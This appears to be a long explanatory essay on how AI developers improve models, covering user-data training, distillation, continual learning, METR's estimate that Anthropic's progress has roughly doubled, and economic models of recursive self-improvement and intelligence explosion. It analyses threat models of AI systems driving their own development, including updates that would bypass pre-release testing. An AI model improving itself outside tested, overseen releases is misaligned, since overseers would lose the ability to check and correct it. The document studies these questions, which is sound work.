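Business customers have stronger protection. By default, Anthropic does not train on chats or coding sessions from its business plans or API, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training*. These exclusions remove much of the professional work that would make the best training tasks. If permission covered only 30% of the logs in the worked example, the number of tasks would fall from 15,000 to 4,500.

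In the European Union, a developer also needs a legal basis for training on personal data, and people can object or ask for their data to be erased. Deleting a log is easy, but developers have no dependable way to remove what a model has already learned from it.

Keeping track of the data is hard even inside a company. Cursor discovered that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on Cursor's benchmark. While SpaceX was buying Cursor, Cursor staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026).

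Outsiders can sometimes learn whether a developer trains on user data, but seldom how much. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of each general-purpose model's training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Anthropic answers "Yes" to the question about user interactions in its summary, *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Developers give yes-or-no answers about sources and a broad size range for each type of data, so a "Yes" could mean a million tokens of user data or a trillion. The highest range for text is more than 10 trillion tokens, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset of these filings.

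By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, had found 80 summaries and considered 46 more missing. It gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's graded summaries C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also reports unclear answers about synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all later releases in its lifecycle, so it doesn't separate the original training data from data used in later updates. Cursor's figure of "trillions of tokens" is vague, but more informative than these filings.

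### Distillation between companies

A company can also use distillation to train its model on the answers of another company's deployed model. It sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. Distillation works particularly well when the answers include the reasoning, because the model being trained can then learn from every token of it.

DeepSeek demonstrated the advantage in 2025 by fine-tuning several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model reached only 47.0% after large-scale RL without R1's examples. DeepSeek had used a great deal of compute to find good solutions by trial and error, and training other models to copy them took comparatively little.

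OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models, and they hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning. This ban is hard to enforce because requests for distillation can look like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged total is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

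Distillation weakens the private loop that Huang's argument suggests. A leading company must release its agents to earn money and gather experience from customers, but every release lets competitors train on the agents' outputs. Competitors can catch up faster this way than by repeating all the training, but to overtake the leader they still need their own RL, data or methods.

### Models that update during use

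All these routes leave a delay between the work and the improved model. Continual learning would shorten this delay by updating the weights during use, so an agent could get better at a job over months, as an employee does. Today's agents mostly keep notes in files instead. These notes help only when the model finds and reads them, and reading them uses part of its context window.

Cursor's five-hour cycle is the closest documented approach in a widely used product. It produces one shared model from all users' interactions, so an agent doesn't specifically learn the habits of the company it works for. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. A full copy of the model for each customer would be unwieldy, since a trillion parameters take up a terabyte at one byte each. Added weights equal to 0.1% of the model would take up only a gigabyte per customer.

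Research systems have gone further on narrower tasks. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2024 that brief training on the examples in each abstract puzzle could raise a small model's accuracy up to sixfold, although they discarded the changes to the model afterwards. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write study notes on a passage and then update its weights on them. It later answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as the updates accumulated, it got worse at questions about earlier passages, a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting.

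*Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) tests repeated training of two agents, one that makes recommendations and one that plays the user. Both learn from their interactions, and the updated pair produces the interactions for the next round. The researchers chose the material for every round in advance, and no real customers took part, so the study shows repeated self-training rather than learning during deployment.

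Frequent updates also leave less time for testing. Cursor's five-hour cycle includes running its test suites on each new version before release. An agent that changed its weights during a customer's job would skip that step, and the test results for the released version would no longer apply to the model doing the work.

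## How much AI agents speed up the research behind the next model

Agents can also improve the next model by doing some of the research behind it. For example, an engineer at an AI company may want to know whether more code in the pre-training text would lower the loss. To find out, the engineer has to write a script that builds the new data mix, do several small training runs, compare the results and decide whether to test the mix at a larger scale. An agent can write the script, start the runs, restart any that crash, plot the losses and suggest the next mix to try. If the company answers more of these questions each month, its next model will be better or come sooner.

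People use the word "speed-up" for several different effects of this help:

- task speed: how much faster someone finishes a particular job, such as writing the script
- researcher output: how much more research one person completes in a week
- research speed: how much faster the company finds better methods
- capability progress: how much faster its best models improve

Even if agents make research tasks much faster, capability progress can speed up only slightly, because it also depends on things that agents don't speed up.

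### From faster code to better models

If a researcher spends half the week writing code and an agent makes that half eight times faster, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 weeks. Output then rises 1.8-fold, assuming every project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. Even an infinitely fast coding agent could only double the researcher's output.

In practice the mix has changed. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. With a fixed mix, the amount of code could not have more than doubled either, so researchers must have moved towards work that uses more of it. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) allows for this with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

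researcher output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code grows eightfold and nothing else increases, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

The result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers now spend only about a sixth of their time coding, and coding must have become 23 times faster to yield eight times as much code. The time this frees raises output 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, researchers now code almost all week, a 4.2-fold speed-up is enough to yield the same amount of code, and output rises 3.1-fold. The kind of code matters more, since Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up code in which mistakes have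 minor consequences.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With the same compute as before, 2.8 times the output makes research 1.8 times as fast.

Better methods are only part of what improves a model, since developers also increase training compute each year. Suppose methods normally supply half of the progress and now improve 1.8 times as fast, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code raises capability progress to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4 times its old rate, an increase of 40%.

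Kwa also gives Anthropic's code output for two earlier quarters, and the same steps apply to them:

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher output | Research speed | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Early 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Spring 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.4× |

Methods may well account for more than half of the progress, since Kaplan calls them the main source of recent gains. If they accounted for all of it, capability progress would speed up as much as research does. Going by the code figures for spring 2026, Anthropic's models therefore seem to have been improving at 1.4 to 1.8 times the old rate. This range is not adjusted for the quality of the code or for AI's help with other work.

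### Code counts and staff surveys

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the eightfold figure but calls it almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. One reason is that AI tends to write longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per job when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and puts researcher output at about twice its old level.

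AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have written by hand. At METR, Kwa has seen staff build a web page for following long agent runs and a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa still thinks researcher output at Anthropic has probably more than doubled, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. This is partly because the calculation assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times faster, the original 2.8 would become 3.2.

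Tom's Hardware also reports from Anthropic's essay that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges, and that in May 2026 it succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. The essay also describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A gain of that size can't carry over to a real training run. If the run's chips already work at 40% of their theoretical speed, better code can make it at most 2.5 times faster.

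OpenAI has published data on how much its researchers use agents. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, reads one of the company's charts as showing that researchers at the 90th percentile used $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At list prices, that is almost $2 million per researcher in a working year, though dprkay guesses that OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that. Researchers evidently find agents worth using, but spending doesn't measure how much more they discover.

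Companies also ask staff how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's survey for Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median gain of 2× and a mean of over 3×, according to *wunan's Shortform*. By March 2026, the median in the company's survey was 4×. Read literally, 4× would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very unlikely.

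Estimates of the speedup depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3× in March 2025 and 2× in March 2026, and they expected 2.5× by March 2027. METR's own staff gave estimates at the low end.

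In a separate review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its earlier research, which found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In a 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

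Agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is long out of date, but people may still misjudge how much agents speed them up. The developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed when the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same relative error, their reported 4× speedup would really be 2.8×, which happens to equal Kwa's first estimate. But nobody has shown that the error stays the same size. People who use agents all day may have learned to judge them better, although agents also let them do more work of doubtful value.

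METR then ran a second trial, but developers had come to rely on AI. This made trials, the best method for measuring productivity, hardest to use with the people who benefited most. Someone who expects an agent to finish a job in ten minutes has little reason to enter it in a trial that may require a day of manual work. METR (2026) explained in February that some developers withheld such jobs and others stayed out of the trial altogether, so the measured gain was probably a lower bound. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off, but METR attributes most of the problem to developers' higher expectations of AI.

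### Contests and discoveries in public

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used for its expenditure horizons, has a public history that doesn't rely on self-reports. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the small model's training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR found that only four of the records credited an AI agent, and each of those also credited a person.

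METR rated the depth of the idea behind each record and placed none of the agents' four in the top two categories. One agent made a calculation use memory more efficiently. Another noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. People had produced deeper ideas, such as Muon, a new method for adjusting weights that Chinese developers later used in frontier-scale models.

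Shallow ideas still matter, since shallow and moderate ones together account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. METR also found the agents' records similar to recent human ones, and four cases are too few to distinguish them. The contest's history up to March 2026 therefore shows little sign that AI sped up progress. But it covers only a tiny model, and it ends before Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for long.

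METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) applies the same idea to whole fields. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected every public series of discoveries they could find and looked for changes in pace. Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while improvements to algorithms showed no dramatic change. Of the three, optimising algorithms is closest to AI research, so the lack of dramatic change there is evidence against a large speed-up. However, the series include only public discoveries. A laboratory that found a much better training method would have good reason to keep it secret, and Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that laboratories are doing so.

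### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR needed a laboratory's internal data to see what the public series miss. Anthropic gave it access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR relies on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

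METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

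Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for this. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

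METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which can also speed up a company's progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic showed METR the training compute used in each domain, so METR had the data to check. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) If compute kept growing at its old rate, it can explain the old rate of progress but not the acceleration. Kaplan's later figures for Anthropic's 2026 models also make a surge in compute unlikely.

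METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of that 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That is within the range of 1.4 to 1.8 from the code figures. This agreement modestly supports METR's estimate, since both numbers are rough and the code figures describe the spring rather than October.

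The public can check METR's estimate of the rate much better than its explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The omitted evidence includes its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, none of which it found likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

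The redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold that applies when AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview left it "well short of" such a doubling, with the gains mostly in engineering and much less in research judgement.

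By August the margin had narrowed. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two, but the private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

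METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

The size of the speed-up surprised some specialists. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

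### Was it AI?

A rival explanation is that Anthropic changed how it trains its models. If nostalgebraist is right that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale RL for reasoning, then Anthropic's acceleration is the same one OpenAI had in 2024, only later, and AI's help with research contributed little to it.

Several facts fit this account. Late 2025 was early for AI to have had a large effect, because the code figures for that quarter imply only a 10–30% gain in capability progress. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed then. The estimate of 1.4 with all developers included also fits, since pooling companies that sped up at different times makes Anthropic's later break look smaller. METR's report also quotes an Anthropic researcher who favours a non-AI explanation, though Anthropic redacted the specific factor.

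The continued fast progress since then is also consistent with nostalgebraist's argument, because a better training method can keep progress faster for years. METR's finding about compute is only a partial answer because, as Ord pointed out, RL compute can grow a great deal from a small base without adding much to total training compute. METR saw separate figures for RL but has not published its detailed reasoning about causes.

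Pre-training provides better evidence that RL alone does not explain the acceleration. The decline in Anthropic's pre-training loss also seems to have sped up in 2026, and RL cannot lower that loss because it is applied after the base model is trained. Something else must have improved too, though not necessarily AI's help with research. Most plausibly, RL or another change in training started the acceleration, and AI's help with research has accounted for a growing share of it since.

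Another possibility is that most of the apparent acceleration came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its predecessors in April 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that if a chart includes only public models, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. According to a passage posted by the forum user andsoitis, Anthropic attributed that model's gain to human research done without meaningful help from AI.

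METR responds that a single jump can't explain its data on unreleased models, whose scores continued to rise steeply after Mythos Preview. Including these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay combined the two explanations by fitting a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line. This fits the data quite well and puts the later rate of progress at 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos was available. By this estimate, progress has sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

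dprkay also points out that Anthropic's smaller Opus models have recently improved even faster than the Mythos line. They may be catching up by learning from the output of Mythos. That would raise their scores quickly for a while without any increase in the rate at which Anthropic finds new methods.

dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. This matches the gradual rise in the code figures, and it is also what one would expect if AI's contribution grew as agents improved. With so few models and such wide error bars, however, the scores can't distinguish a gradual curve from a straight line with a break or a jump. A year from now they should be more useful. A single change in training predicts a steady rate, while a growing contribution from agents predicts a rising one, unless something else slows the research.

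### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled capability progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards along the chain Kwa followed from code to research speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts.

Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from better methods. If training compute keeps growing as before, research must go (1 + s)/s times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That is 3 times as fast if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds, the range that Cotra considers reasonable. Cotra widens the range of 2.5 to 3 times to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

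If labour and experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make research 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12×.

This is much more than the 2.5 to 2.8 that Kwa inferred for the spring. Part of the difference may be real, since agents have improved since then and Kwa counted only their help with code. Another part comes from the assumptions. With METR's figures, AI alone raises progress to 1.7 times the old rate. If methods supply 90% of normal progress, which would be consistent with Kaplan's account, research has to go only (0.9 + 0.72)/0.9 = 1.8 times as fast, and labour 1.8² = 3.2 times as fast. If they supply half (s = 0.5), labour has to go about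 six times as fast. A speed-up of three to six times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, is easier to reconcile with the code figures and with the 4× in the March survey.

The faster pace is also hard to sustain, even if the speed-up from agents stays constant, because researchers use up the easier improvements sooner and each new one takes more work than the last. To keep progress at twice its earlier rate without faster growth in compute, Anthropic would need its agents to contribute more every month.

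## When feedback makes growth self-reinforcing: the models

Whether agents can keep raising their contribution depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but people disagree about how strong it must be to count. In a 2026 note, two METR researchers list three uses of the term. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it whenever a model's abilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert uses it only when the feedback makes growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that designs and develops its own successor without people.

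RSI began years ago by the loosest definition, but by Favaro and Clark's it had not begun when they wrote in June 2026. Full autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. AI could do all the research on its successor while progress slowed because each new idea took more work than the last, or progress could speed up for years with people still involved. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who conflated the two in 1965 when he wrote that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a more careful standard, under which each system in a sequence must help produce the next, and further improvements must keep getting larger or require fewer and fewer resources.

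Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which feedback is strong enough to keep growth speeding up without faster growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Their test is stricter than this definition because it holds those inputs constant. Self-reinforcing growth requires only that a gain in capability raises the rate of later gains, which can happen even while overall growth slows.

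### How real feedback can fade

Imagine that a better agent improves a laboratory's methods by one unit, and that this lets the next cycle of research find k further units it would otherwise have missed. Those k units yield k² more in the cycle after that, and so on:

total gain = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is below 1

When k is below 1, each cycle adds less than the last and the feedback dies out, but the total can still be much larger than the original gain. It is twice the original gain at k = 0.5 and five times at k = 0.8. At k = 1 every cycle adds as much as the original gain, so the total has no limit, and above 1 each cycle adds more than the last.

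It is hard to tell from the early cycles which case applies. If the original gain counts as the first cycle, the total gain after three cycles is 2.4 units at k = 0.8 and 3.3 units at k = 1.1. Noisy benchmarks could easily hide that difference. After 20 cycles, the totals are 4.9 and 57 units.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks a number much like k into parts that someone could measure. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, it has a threshold at 1:

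R = χ × a / σ

- a is how much one more unit of capability could raise the productivity of research
- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next model
- σ is how much harder one unit of progress makes further progress

If a is 20%, χ is one half and σ is 8%, then R is 1.25 and gains grow from cycle to cycle. If σ is 12% instead, R is 0.83 and gains shrink.

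The formula does not include the lab's speed. A lab with twice as many chips and staff finds improvements faster, but it also uses up the easy ones faster. So in this model, rapid progress is not evidence that R exceeds 1, and R can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is compatible with R above or below 1.

A delay in the feedback loop doesn't change the threshold for self-reinforcing growth, but it limits how fast the growth can be. If an improvement takes time τ to lead to better research, an extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ. With R = 1.25 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least a year and a half to double, no matter how many chips the laboratory has.

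R can also fall as research advances. In one version of Burtsev's model, capability x runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and σ equals 2/(1 − x). If the strength of feedback, χ × a, stays at 5, R starts at 2.5 and drops to 1 at x = 0.6 and 0.5 at x = 0.8. This fall in R would end a burst of acceleration unless a new approach moved the limit.

Companies also learn from one another, so gains can grow across the industry even if no single company has a self-amplifying loop. Suppose each unit of progress at one of two companies leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other. Each company's gains would fade if it worked alone, but the combined gains grow because each unit leads to 1.1 more across the two.

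### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have long studied the contest between research effort and the growing difficulty of ideas. The usual starting point is a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it gives the amount by which algorithmic efficiency rises in a short period:

increase in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency
- L is research effort
- δ is the productivity of a researcher
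- λ, at most 1, measures how well extra researchers add to one another's work rather than duplicate it
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If the workforce is constant and β is above zero, that rate falls as A rises. If λ and β are both 1, a laboratory has to double its staff every time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

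AI can supply that staff. If it does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

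Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this feedback with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the times shrink so fast that the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

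For any r, and with no loss from duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Efficiency in the formula then becomes infinite after 81 days, though physical limits would prevent this. Even with r = 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in less than a year.

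These calculations assume that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that nothing guarantees this. Unlike two factories making cars, two research teams can duplicate each other's work by finding the same idea. In the explosive toy case, the number of papers needed grows 1.5-fold with each doubling. If doubling the researchers multiplied useful output by only 1.4, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, and growth would slow instead of exploding.

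### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from human research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. The 2025 report collects Epoch AI's central estimates for five fields:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a logic problem) | 3.5 |

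Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the margins of error are wide. For computer vision, the field closest to modern AI, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that straddle 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data on both effort and results very imperfect.

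It is hard to estimate r partly because nobody records research effort directly, so analysts count researchers or publications instead. If efficiency triples in a year and effort also triples, r is 1. If effort actually doubled, r is 1.6, and if it grew fivefold, r is 0.7. Software progress is also hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, frequent measurements of it are rare. For language models, researchers have had to assume a constant rate of improvement, even though reasoning models may have changed that rate.

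Eth and Davidson raise the estimates to a best guess of between 1 and 4, because faster training, better use of finished models and new abilities multiply one another's benefits. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing, and some of it may have depended on that growth. At the bottom of this range each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top about 71% as long. The adjustments are guesses, and the resulting range includes both progress that soon fizzles out and explosive growth.

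Another mismatch is that the computer-vision estimate concerns efficiency gains in training a model, while the toy model concerns gains in running one. The value of r must also fall eventually, because software can't become infinitely efficient on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson don't know where the limit on efficiency lies, but they see no reason to expect it just above human-level AI.

### A chain of effects

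Today people and agents do the research together, so the efficiency of AI labour alone does not determine how much gets done. The nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore describe the loop as a chain. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

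strength = r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability)

Acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1. In a first calibration, Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate from past models that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Those 4.5 points would have to double research effort to sustain an acceleration, which is a continuously compounded increase of 15% per ECI point.

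They then compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If staff were four times as productive as before by spring 2026, as they reported, each point added about 9% to their productivity. The strength of the loop would then be 0.56, well below 1.

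If chips and staff keep growing at constant rates, feedback of that size eventually raises the growth rate in the model to 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times what those inputs would produce without feedback, as in the k model. A company could therefore sustain about twice its old pace without crossing the threshold, but its progress would slow if its chips and staff stopped growing.

METR's note calls the calibration "very loose", and small changes to its inputs can reverse the conclusion. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If research has sped up 1.8-fold, as Kwa's calculation implies for the spring, each point has added less than 4% on average. But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If productivity had gone from two to four times its old level over the last four points, each of those would have added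 more than the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. One sign is that Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in a test of decisions about AI research, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as in one estimate based on benchmark scores, r rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9% per point, almost exactly the gain attributed to Claude. If research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 23%. Faster growth in effort is plausible because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is good evidence that the feedback loop has some effect, but weak evidence that its strength is below 1.

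The chain also assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. An appendix to the paper gives an extreme counterexample, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithmic improvements have also tended to help most at large scale, though this may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. If their chip supply were frozen, they would have good reason to look for methods that improve small training runs.

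Even a feedback loop above 1 may produce only a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half, and further improvements to it reduce the total very little. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to optimise algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could improve faster and faster at programming and other work that can be checked automatically, while improving slowly at work that is hard to grade.

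They take these obstacles seriously but find none decisive. METR concludes in its note that it "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". In a 2025 METR forecasting study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. Those forecasts came before most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

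### Growth towards infinity

In continuous models such as Jones's, capability reaches infinity at a definite date if its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to capability itself. For example, if capability A starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² per year, it reaches 2 after six months, 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and infinity after one year. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case.

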